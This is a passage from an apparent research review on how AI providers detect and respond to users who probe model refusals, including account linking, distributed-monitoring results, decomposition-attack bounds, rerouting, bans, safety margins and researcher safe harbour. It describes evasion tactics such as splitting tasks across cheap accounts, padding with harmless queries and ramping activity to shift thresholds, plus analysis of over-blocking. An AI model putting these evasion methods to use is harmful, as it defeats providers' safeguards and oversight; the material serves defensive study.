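They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for individual prompts to 0.86 for users. A smaller model the researchers had trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers who mixed in more harmless questions could still raise the false-positive rate considerably.

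The harmful users in this test split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions. Like probers, they reveal little in each message, but they want the answers rather than information about where the model's refusals are weak. The simulated innocent users' questions were derived from a dataset of questions that models readily answer, so the test doesn't show how many real customers the detector would flag.

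These results suggest that history helps when a detector can pick out the relevant parts. For probing, those are probably the refusals and the messages the user sent right after them.

### Tests that make detectors look better than they are

A detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless conversations researchers test it on. Sheta and colleagues first compared 537 human-written attacks with 183 harmless, model-written conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, and got an AUC of 0.98. When they replaced the model-written conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, the AUC fell to 0.76. The threshold they had chosen using the model-written conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

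The artificial conversations were polite, tidy and mostly two messages long, while the real ones were about as long as the attacks and included emotional and sensitive subjects. A detector can separate tidy conversations from attacks without learning anything about harmful intent. The choice of attack matters just as much. The detector did no better than guessing when it scored single messages from successful attacks that another model generated.

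Mishra and colleagues examined a public collection of 1,800 conversations in which every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages could separate them perfectly. This is a serious concern for any detector that uses length as evidence. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, uses six features: the number of messages, the average, highest and variance of the suspicion scores, the rate of topic change, and how sharply the conversation changes direction. It bases its picture of normal use on 150 harmless conversations. Even a detector that flagged none of 150 such conversations could wrongly flag 2% of harmless conversations in general.

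The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on its threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds to catch 90% of artificial attacks, two versions of their trained detector flagged 80% and 100% of 1,000 real chats. When they instead used the real chats to choose a threshold, one version flagged none of them and still caught all the artificial attacks. This result is partly circular because they measured false positives on the same chats they used to set the threshold.

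Attacks written by people were harder to detect. At a threshold chosen on artificial conversations, a version of the detector caught only 21% of them and flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats of the same length. It ranked attacks above harmless chats quite well (AUC 0.92), but the threshold was wrong for these conversations. A provider would therefore need to recalibrate a detector on its own traffic, and it may have very few confirmed examples of probing to use.

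### A worked example of accumulating evidence

A provider can also add up evidence in a way that has a clear statistical meaning. Suppose it records only whether a message rewords a request that the system has just refused. This is true of 40% of a prober's messages and 5% of everyone else's. The numbers are invented. For each message, the provider adds the natural logarithm of how much likelier the event is for a prober:

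rewording after a refusal: ln(0.40 / 0.05) = +2.08

any other message: ln(0.60 / 0.95) = −0.46

On average, a prober's total rises by 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.56 per message, while an innocent user's falls by 0.33.

The provider flags the account when the total reaches 6.8, at which point the messages are about 900 times as likely from a prober as from anyone else. A typical prober adds 0.56 per message and so reaches the threshold in about 12 messages, or slightly more because the total usually jumps past it. Someone who rewords every refused request can reach it in four. If the assumptions hold, an innocent user has at most about a one in 900 chance of ever reaching it.

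However, a ratio of 900 to 1 leaves substantial doubt when probers are rare. If one account in a thousand belongs to a prober, about half of the accounts flagged with a total of 6.8 would be innocent.

The calculation also assumes that each message is independent of the others once we know whether the sender is a prober. But someone who rewords a request and is refused again will often reword it again. If messages were independent, an innocent user's chance of rewording in four particular messages in a row would be 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If each rewording has a 50% chance of leading to another, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5³, or one in 160. Four in a row is enough for a flag, so the test could wrongly flag many more people than intended. The provider could reduce this error by counting a run of rewordings of one request as a single event.

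The rates can also change. If the provider releases an over-cautious model and innocent users begin to reword in more than about 18% of their messages, their totals will rise on average instead of falling. Given enough messages, the test would flag nearly all of these users.

A prober can exploit the negative scores as well. Five ordinary questions after each rewording are enough to stop the total from rising. Months of normal use would push an account's total so far below zero that a new burst of probing might not bring it to the threshold. The provider can prevent this by never letting the total fall below zero, but then every innocent account will reach the threshold if its owner sends enough messages. Under the same assumptions, this takes at least 900 messages on average.

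### Why most flags may be wrong

The rarity of probing lowers the share of correct flags for every detector, even one without the independence problem. In the clinical-training study, 91% of the best classifier's flags were right in preliminary tests, but only 75% were right in the final test. The classifier wrongly flagged a similar share of harmless messages each time, about 9% in the preliminary tests and 8% in the final one. But jailbreaks made up about half of the messages in the preliminary tests, judging from the published scores, and only 22% in the final one. If only one message in a thousand were a jailbreak, about one flag in 95 would be right.

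Now suppose that a provider has a million accounts and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, belong to probers. Its detector catches 90% of probers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It can then add a second check of the same quality for the accounts that the first one flagged:

| Method | Probers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
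| Two independent checks | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false flags | 810 | About 5,000 | 14% |

These figures are also invented, but the assumed detector is better than most of those above. An independent second check removes nearly all the false flags and misses only 90 more probers. If the two checks make the same mistakes, the benefit mostly disappears.

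Repeating the single check makes its errors more harmful. If the provider runs it every month and the errors fall on different people each time, the provider will wrongly flag about 11% of innocent users at least once in a year. If the errors keep falling on the same people, fewer users are affected, but those who write in a second language or work in security may be flagged every month.

Two detectors that both react to rewording are unlikely to be independent, because an over-cautious model will cause errors in both. A better second check would use different evidence, such as whether the refused request was dangerous or whether the user's claims contradict one another. A human reviewer could also help, but a reviewer who sees the detector's result before reading the conversation may simply agree with it.

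## Can probing be recognised when it is spread over many accounts?

A provider that judges each account separately will usually miss a prober who uses many accounts, because no single account does enough to stand out. It has a better chance if shared payment cards, networks or devices link the accounts. If nothing links them, the provider has to look for similarities in their prompts, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Most of that evidence concerns attackers who copied a model or divided up a harmful task, so it applies to probing only indirectly.

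### What it costs to stay under the threshold

Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 flagged messages, and an attacker needs 100,000 flagged attempts to find a reliable gap. These numbers are invented, although UK AISI's automated attack sent several times 100,000 queries to each company. The attacker could use 5,000 accounts until each is banned, or use 5,264 and stop each at 19 flags to avoid any bans. Splitting the work loses very little information, because the attacker can collect the results from every account in one file.

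The accounts may also be cheap. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older published prices for Google accounts to estimate that a phone-verified account costs about 15 cents, nearly all of it for phone verification. At that price, 5,000 accounts cost about $730. One SIM card can verify several accounts, and using each card for five lowers the total to between $170 and $450.

The provider could ban accounts after five flags instead of 20, which would raise the number of accounts needed to 20,000. But suppose its classifier wrongly flags 1% of an innocent user's messages, at random. Over 500 messages, the user would have a less than one-in-a-million chance of reaching 20 flags but a 56% chance of reaching five. The lower threshold would cost the attacker about $2,200 more and ban over half of the provider's regular customers.

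### Linking accounts through payment, network and device data

A better remedy is to find the accounts that belong together and count their flags jointly. If the provider can sort the 5,000 accounts into 50 groups of 100 and allows each group 20 flags, the attacker gets 1,000 attempts instead of 100,000. Several kinds of data can help with this, but innocent users may share the same details and attackers can hide them:

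| Evidence | What accounts may share | How an attacker can avoid it | Innocent users who may share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A card or billing address | Using many cards, or someone else's account | Employees of one company |
| Network | An internet address | Sending traffic through many home connections | Students on one campus |
| Device | Browser and hardware settings | Using software that imitates a different device for each account | Visitors using a library computer |
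| Timing | Bursts of activity at the same moments | Adding random delays | A class doing an exercise |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic describes several signs that linked the accounts. It says that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

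Anthropic also explains what made the accounts harder to link. Moonshot used several types of account, so its activity looked less like a single operation. One proxy service, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sometimes the account data leads to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals stole companies' keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The payment details for that key would presumably have identified the victim. Paying people online to create accounts causes a similar problem. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts this way for about $252. A search for accounts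 with a common creator would probably have missed these, because real people made them separately.

Attackers can automate much of this. Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026) describes a fraudster whose software opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, using home internet connections and a separate fake device for each account. Fingerprint sells device identification, so it has an interest in making this sound common. But the case shows why a provider can't assume it will be able to link a determined attacker's accounts.

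### Grouping similar requests

Batch-level monitoring can compare the messages themselves. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this against attackers who split a hacking task among many accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack.

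The researchers hid their attacks among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor without the grouping caught 75% with a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% and the monitor without grouping caught 55%, both with an error rate of about 1.5%. A real provider would have far more harmless traffic than this, and a 1.5% error rate would affect 15,000 of every million harmless conversations.

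Six people spent two months attacking the system under 1,159 user identities. Some used ordinary jailbreaks and kept reusing variants of the same attempt even after switching identity. The system flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions. A prober who tests many wordings of one request would probably leave a similar trail.

The testers also found that changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack among several groups and delay its detection, so Brown and colleagues had the system check neighbouring groups as well. The testers were helped in finding weaknesses by seeing the system's suspicion scores, which most attackers can't see.

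### Finding accounts that move together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider can detect from messages alone when it can't link any accounts. The study, an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, uses real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and treats each internet address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors on about a million messages, fixed every setting, and then ran them once on 17 later weeks of data not used in the design.

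Khilar added 50 simulated accounts to each test week. Together they sent about 1,640 messages a week, and in the main test these were mathematics questions whose answers could help train a copy of the model. Each account sent about as many messages as a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

The most robust detector begins by recording which subjects each account asks about, then subtracts the normal mix of subjects from the previous four weeks. The result has a size, which is how far the account differs from ordinary traffic, and a direction, which is the subjects it favours. A student who asks only about chemistry differs greatly, towards chemistry, while an attacker's account that mixes mathematics with ordinary chat differs slightly, towards mathematics.

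The detector looks for many accounts that depart in the same direction, however far each one departs. It can therefore ignore the chemistry student and pick out 50 accounts that all lean slightly towards mathematics. The group gets a high score if its questions concentrate on a broad subject but are not near-copies of one another. The detector then compares this score with those from past weeks.

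### Why ordinary users set the limit

Groups of ordinary users also behave alike. A homework deadline may lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. The provider must set its threshold high enough that even the most distinctive innocent group goes unflagged in nearly every week.

Suppose that in 99 of the past 100 weeks, the most distinctive innocent group scored below 5.5. A provider that accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100 would set its threshold at 5.5. It would then miss a campaign that scored 5, even if innocent groups rarely score that high.

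If a campaign behaves exactly like some innocent group, the limit is stricter:

highest possible detection rate = *a* / *p*

Here *a* is the share of weeks in which the provider accepts a false alarm, and *p* is the share of weeks in which such an innocent group appears. If the group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, no detector can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time, because anything that sets off an alarm for the campaign would also set one off for the innocent group.

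### What the detectors caught

Khilar tested the direction-based detector alongside two related ones. The table shows how often they raised an alarm in the 17 weeks, with ranges where Khilar repeated a test with different software or larger groups of accounts:

| What the accounts sent | Direction-based detector | Two related detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions from a dataset | 100% | 86% to 100% |
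| Half dataset questions, half ordinary messages | 50% to 96% | 0% |
| Real users' messages, chosen to include more mathematics | 3% to 4% | 0% |
| A harmless mathematics benchmark, run from ten accounts | 100% | 87% to 97% |

The detectors raised false alarms in at most 2.5% of weeks, against a target of 1%. They reliably caught simple campaigns, and one detector also caught campaigns that the attacker had disguised with ordinary messages. But harmless benchmarking set off the alarm about as often as copying did. The detectors flag accounts that shift towards a subject together, and a person still has to find out why the accounts shifted.

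An alarm also doesn't identify everyone involved. In tests on the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts one detector flagged were part of the campaign, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The results are much worse at larger scale. The 50 simulated accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When Khilar tried larger populations, where they made up 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns and kept false alarms rare. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 accounts would be 0.05%.

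An attacker can also make a campaign look normal by increasing activity gradually during the weeks that set the detection threshold. When the simulated accounts did this, the best detector's success rate on simple campaigns fell from 98% to 32%. The sample is small, at seventeen weeks. Khilar is unusually open about the failures and published all 74 of the predictions that turned out to be wrong, out of 184 written down before the experiments.

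Some real attackers are better disguised than any in the table. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' live conversations through Claude and training on the answers. Khilar cites one such operation that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Because the requests came from real users, a detector that looks only at messages may find nothing unusual. Khilar did not simulate this kind of traffic.

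### Which results apply to probing

Khilar studied copying, but probing accounts must also differ from ordinary users to be detected. If a provider releases an over-cautious model, thousands of people may reword the same refused question in the same week. Hundreds who don't know one another may try a jailbreak the evening it is posted on Reddit. A detector could easily mistake either group for one prober with many accounts.

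Probing should be easier to detect than copying in one respect. A model's mathematical ability can be copied with questions that trigger no safeguard, but anyone looking for the refusal boundary has to trigger some refusals. The provider can therefore limit its search to accounts with a recent flag or refusal.

Searching only flagged accounts could make the scale problem much smaller. Suppose a service has a million accounts and one prober owns 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. That is well below the level at which Khilar's detectors stopped working. If the provider flags all of the prober's accounts and 2% of the others in a given week, it has 24,900 accounts to search. The prober owns about 20% of those, which is within the range where the detectors did well.

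The numbers are invented, and the 20% may be misleading. Innocent users with flags are probably more alike than users in general, because many of them work in security or medicine and ask about the same things. That would make the prober's accounts harder to distinguish from theirs. If the prober had only 50 accounts, they would make up about 0.25% of the flagged ones. Gentle probes, such as a change of tone with no forbidden request, may not produce a flag at all.

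Probers who want reliable measurements may have to send the same wording about 200 times, and that many copies of an unusual message are easy to find, however many accounts send them. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in the largest copying campaign it has reported, which involved more than 151 million exchanges, because they all used one fixed prompt. A prober can vary the wording to avoid being linked this way, but then can't be sure whether a different result came from the new wording or from chance.

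Disguise probably hampers a prober less than it hampers someone copying a model. In Khilar's tests, copying campaigns that escaped every detector transferred at most 42% as much ability as a detectable one, partly because the ordinary messages taught the copy nothing. A prober who adds ordinary messages loses little more than the price of sending them, but these messages won't help much if the provider looks only at flagged ones.

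### When nothing links the identities

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a mathematical reason for pessimism. In their August 2026 preprint, an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, requests them under different identities, and combines the answers elsewhere. Their main result assumes that:

- The provider sees every message and knows exactly what each answer would contribute, but can't tell who will combine the answers.
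- Innocent users ask for the same pieces, and nothing visible distinguishes their requests from the attacker's, even on later attempts.
- Anyone whom the provider refuses, innocent or not, tries again until they succeed or have made *R* attempts.

The lowest attack success rate that any defence can achieve is then:

success = 1 − *β* / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*])

or zero if this is negative. *β* is the share of innocent requests for these pieces that the provider refuses. *d* is the smallest share of innocent users' tasks that it would have to block to stop one essential piece of every harmful task. With *d* at 0.0506, a value from the researchers' tests, and *β* at 1%, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time with one attempt per piece, 96% with five and nearly 99% with sixteen.

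Retries help the attacker because the provider can stop a persistent attacker only by refusing the same piece every time. It can't tell the attacker from innocent users who want that piece, so it must refuse them every time too, and each of them uses up *R* refusals instead of one. A fixed budget of refusals therefore stops fewer attacks. If the provider instead counts each innocent person it never answers as one denial, however often they try, extra attempts make no difference and a 1% budget leaves the attacker at about 80%.

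An attacker who learns from refusals can do better against a particular defence. In the simulations, an attacker who adapted based only on whether each request got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who always used the same approach.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, including one that blocked nothing, on 91 artificial hacking tasks and 11,393 innocent requests. They allowed each policy to refuse up to 1% of the innocent requests and up to 0.5% of unrelated ones. No policy reliably stopped the attacks while staying within both limits. One policy, adapted from Brown and colleagues' grouping method, blocked nothing at the setting chosen for it.

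This result applies best to probes that innocent users might also send, such as a role change or an ambiguous question. It applies less well to the pattern in Google's clearest case, a plainly dangerous request with a series of excuses. The provider can refuse such requests every time because few innocent people send them. But refusals don't stop the probing, because the prober wants to observe them, so the provider also has to limit how many one person can collect.

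### What retry limits and identity checks would change

A retry limit does little by itself in the hardest case, since an attacker with one attempt per piece succeeds 80% of the time. It does more when innocent users keep using accounts the provider recognises, because the provider can then trust those accounts and be stricter with new ones. In the most favourable arrangement Sun and colleagues tested, a provider that refused 1% of innocent requests could stop every attacker who had one attempt. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did.

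A limit on each account doesn't restrict a person who can open more, so the provider has to link the accounts or make new ones expensive. *SoK* (2023) gives rough prices of $25 to $300 for a fake credit card and $200 for a fake identity document. The 5,000 accounts in the earlier example cost $730 with phone verification. They would cost between $125,000 and $1.5 million if each needed its own card, and $1 million if each needed its own document.

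That would deter most individuals, though perhaps not a government or a large company. Some attackers would avoid the expense by using stolen keys or accounts whose owners had already passed the check. Fingerprint reports that the fraudster with the automated accounts also lured people to fake verification sites, let them prove their identity, and then took over their verified sessions.

Linking even some of a campaign's accounts can help, because the provider can combine those links with what the accounts ask. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found between 96% and 100% of the whole campaign. The conditions were favourable, since the detector knew how many accounts to look for and Khilar set its threshold using the test data. Still, a provider that linked 1,500 of the 5,000 accounts through shared cards might find many of the others from their messages.

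A provider can also test a suspicion by experiment. Khilar suggests slowing down a suspected group of accounts at randomly chosen times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work. But it raised a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs in which an innocent team switched to backup accounts. The test also took twelve weekly rounds.

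## Which actions against suspected probing help, and whom do they harm?

A provider can take mild action on weak evidence, but a ban needs much stronger evidence because an innocent user may be unable to undo it. When probers are rare, most flags may be wrong, so the best first response is usually to withhold dangerous help without blocking the user. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their actions against suspicious users in some detail but say much less about how many attackers each action stops, so the case for each action is based mainly on how it works.

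| Action | What it stops | What a prober may learn | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally and keep a record | Nothing at the time | How the system really responds | Some privacy |
| Steer the response | Some harmful detail | That answers have become more cautious | A less useful answer, perhaps with no explanation |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | Use of the stronger model's extra abilities | That a classifier reacted | A worse answer |
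| Slow or limit use | Large numbers of attempts | That the account has attracted attention | Delays, or days without access |
| Require identity | Cheap replacement accounts | That verified users can get more | Exclusion of people who don't qualify |
| Suspend or ban | Further use of the account | Roughly how much the provider tolerates | Lost work and access |

### Recording and steering

Answering normally makes sense when the answer is harmless in itself, as it usually is after a greeting or a change of tone. The prober learns how the model really responds, and the provider gets a record that may help it interpret later messages. That record doesn't justify giving an answer that would help someone build a weapon.

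OpenAI doesn't store content from some business customers, an arrangement called zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company applies additional checks to these customers' individual requests and may cut off a reply partway through if the request looks suspicious. A provider that can't look back at earlier messages has more reason to block suspicious ones as they arrive.

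Steering changes the model's answer without ending the conversation. If a classifier suspects that a user wants spam or malware, Anthropic can add cautionary instructions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic can also restrict a single feature. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it prepared a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. The account owners could still use Claude for other work.

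Steering also spoils a prober's measurements, because answers from before the change can't be compared with answers from after it. But innocent users may get worse help without knowing why, which was the objection to the hidden limit on Fable 5. Anthropic apologised for that limit and told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

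OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company reroutes requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 when its monitors detect possible hacking. Similarly, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to one of its Opus models. This works well when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra abilities, because an innocent user still gets an answer. Both companies tell the user about the switch. A prober can use that notice as a signal, but an innocent user needs it to judge the answer and report a mistake.

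Diverting tasks to a weaker model may lower average quality only slightly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself in Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the weaker model may not explain the whole gap.

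An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Tech Jacks Solutions repeats an early Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of sessions had a diversion, but the share could be close to 100% for someone whose work always involves the blocked subject.

The harm is greater when a provider diverts a whole account. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags could send all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. He points to dozens of developers' reports of false positives. These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, but they show that ordinary programming set off the monitor. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

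### Slowing an account and limiting its use

OpenAI can hold back a response while it runs an additional automated check. OpenAI says on a help page about GPT-5.6 that after an account makes many risky requests, it may temporarily check everything the account sends, including messages about unrelated subjects. Further risky requests can extend this period. The delays slow automated probing. They inconvenience an innocent user only slightly on a single question, but much more on a long programming job.

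The notice that users see now reveals less. An older version mentioned "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", so a prober could tell that the account's history mattered. The newer one says only that the request needs more checks, so neither a prober nor an innocent user can tell whether the latest message or earlier ones caused the delay.

When OpenAI withholds an answer, it advises users to try again with a narrower request that focuses on a defensive purpose. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. The advice to retry is sensible for someone refused by mistake, but a prober can follow it too. A detector may also flag an innocent user who follows it as a prober.

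According to OpenAI's guide to the checks it introduced with GPT-5, businesses that repeatedly send high-risk requests receive an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the business loses access to the model. OpenAI recommends that developers attach a safety identifier, a code that stands for one end user, so that it can block that person instead of the whole business. Without these codes, someone could in principle get a company's chatbot shut down by sending it forbidden requests.

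The codes don't remove the risk of a mistake. For suspected hacking, OpenAI promises human review and warnings before it temporarily cuts off an individual, and a business can appeal before the seven-day period ends. But the GPT-5 guide says that after a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier from its models and currently can't unblock it. An honest customer is more likely to keep the blocked identity and lose access than an attacker, who may be able to register with the application again under another name.

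### Asking who the user is

Identity checks are most useful when the same request could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets security professionals verify their identity. Approved defenders then get fewer classifier refusals when they analyse malware or look for vulnerabilities, although OpenAI still blocks malicious activity such as stealing credentials.

Approval can also be narrow. OpenAI limits one kind of access, Daybreak Blue, to a particular person or service and to a particular project, model and product. Daybreak Blue doesn't include the company's specialist hacking models, and another kind of access, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. So someone who steals an approved account doesn't automatically get everything OpenAI offers to defenders.

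Verifying users' identities doesn't prove they have good intentions, but it makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new account. It also excludes people. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biologist complains that the restrictions limit half of their work and that they can't apply as an individual. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's help page restricts its biology programme to eligible researchers at approved organisations. Independent researchers may have the same need for access but no institution to vouch for them.

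### Suspensions and bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but that isn't the error rate for all bans, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. Someone who ran thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, while an innocent user has more reason to appeal but may give up or open another account.

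If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic reviewed each case correctly, the 42,000 reversals would be all the mistakes, or about 0.4% of bans. If only one in five appealed, there would be about 210,000 mistakes, or 1.8%. Reviewers can also make errors, and some appeals may be about bans from an earlier period. The published figures aren't detailed enough to show which estimate is closer.

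The figures also don't show how many of the accounts belonged to probers. The total covers violations of Anthropic's usage policy, terms of service and rules on supported regions. The 11.4 million could therefore include accounts of people in unsupported countries who never sent a suspicious message.

A provider can sometimes ban users without knowing their purpose. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes scientists who got around Anthropic's regional controls and disguised the purpose of their research. This evasion gave Anthropic a reason to ban their accounts without proving that they wanted a weapon. It did not name the scientists, partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

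A ban for suspected probing is easiest to justify when someone keeps making plainly dangerous requests or has evaded earlier restrictions, and much harder after only a few odd messages. A prober with spare accounts can also learn from a ban how many flags the provider tolerates.

### Why a provider may block harmless requests

A provider can also act before it suspects anyone, by making the refusal boundary itself less useful to a prober. In its account of Fable 5's hacking classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that a request could serve an attacker or a defender:

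| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
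| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the classifiers will block some by mistake |

The blocked requests in the last two categories make up the safety margin. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It knew this would block reasonable requests and frustrate users, but accepted that because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

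A simplified example shows why the size of the margin matters. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100, and answers become dangerous at 70. A provider with a narrow margin blocks every request that scores 65 or more. If a prober finds wording that makes requests look 20 points safer, a dangerous request that would have scored 80 scores 60 and gets through.

With a wide margin, the provider blocks every request that scores 40 or higher. The same wording gets a harmless request at 55 through, but the dangerous one still scores 60, so the classifier blocks it. To get any dangerous answer, the prober has to lower the score by more than 30 points. A prober who finds the threshold at 40 learns where the classifier starts blocking harmless requests, which gives little help with requests above 70.

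This protection also blocks some requests from honest users. Suppose that 0.5% of their requests score between 65 and 70, and another 3% score between 40 and 65. Out of a million honest requests, the narrow margin blocks 5,000 and the wide one blocks 35,000. This mainly affects people who often work near the boundary, such as security engineers, while someone who uses the model for recipes may never notice.

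The margin also makes real probers harder to pick out, because when a provider refuses more innocent people, more of them reword their requests and try again. A wide margin doesn't help much against a disguise that the classifier can't interpret at all, because a very dangerous request might then look completely harmless. The margin may also be wide for some kinds of disguise and thin for others.

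### A breach of the margin

Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July.

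Anthropic argues that the bypass reached only borderline behaviour. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little new help, although Anthropic was judging its own safeguards. The exploit code is harder to call borderline than the rest, because Anthropic's categories class exploit development as high-risk.

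The episode shows a practical weakness of safety margins. A company may know that a bypass has exposed only low-risk help, but outsiders see that someone has defeated a safeguard and need some way to judge how much the bypass matters.

### How severe is a gap that a prober finds?

Anthropic has proposed a draft scale with five levels, from 0 for an informational finding to 4 for a critical one. It adds scores for four factors:

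- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the finding stays at level 0 whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic may set the final level higher than the calculated one, but not lower.

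A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public or very easy to find. It scores zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A technique that a curious user could find in an afternoon therefore counts as more serious than an equally useful one that only specialists could find. UK AISI's automated attack took months to develop, so it would presumably have scored low when it was new.

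The draft's treatment of confidentiality is questionable, because a reporter's silence doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same gap. If the reporter found it in ten minutes, an attacker may find it the next day, yet the draft can be read as scoring it zero. It would be safer to score how hard the gap is to find separately from how many people know about it.

Anthropic's earlier outline of the scale also scores techniques lower for ease of weaponization if they need skilled prompting and many retries. The need for skill does hinder attackers, but a program can retry with little human effort, as UK AISI's automated attack did.

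### Should researchers have protection?

Independent researchers find some of these gaps, and they risk the same penalties as attackers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues say they knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They also report, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that researchers avoided more sensitive subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from people who chose to do such research, so it can't show how many others the rules deterred.

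An obvious objection is that attackers would claim the same protection, and some already pose as testers. Anthropic reports that the people behind an espionage campaign told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and doing defensive testing. Even a record of rewarded research can mislead. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected official rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the extortionist had broken into.

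Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what researchers do, not on what they call themselves. Anyone found in a later review to have broken the law or ignored disclosure rules would lose that protection. The paper also proposes that universities and non-profits approve researchers, so that a company can't exclude its critics. Each institution would have traceable access keys and be responsible for any misuse.

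Judging good faith after the fact works better for lawsuits than for decisions about live access to a model. If someone posing as a researcher gets instructions for a weapon, they will still have them after a later finding of bad faith.

A provider could meet much of the researchers' need by protecting their accounts from bans while leaving the safeguards on. A tester measuring how often a classifier fails can count its refusals without having the provider switch it off. Requiring testers to name an institution and limiting their request volume would make the exemption from bans less attractive to attackers. Researchers who study what a model could do without its safeguards would still need special access.

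### Disclosure, rewards and vetted access

Companies already offer researchers several routes, but each leaves something out:

| Route | What the researcher gets | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
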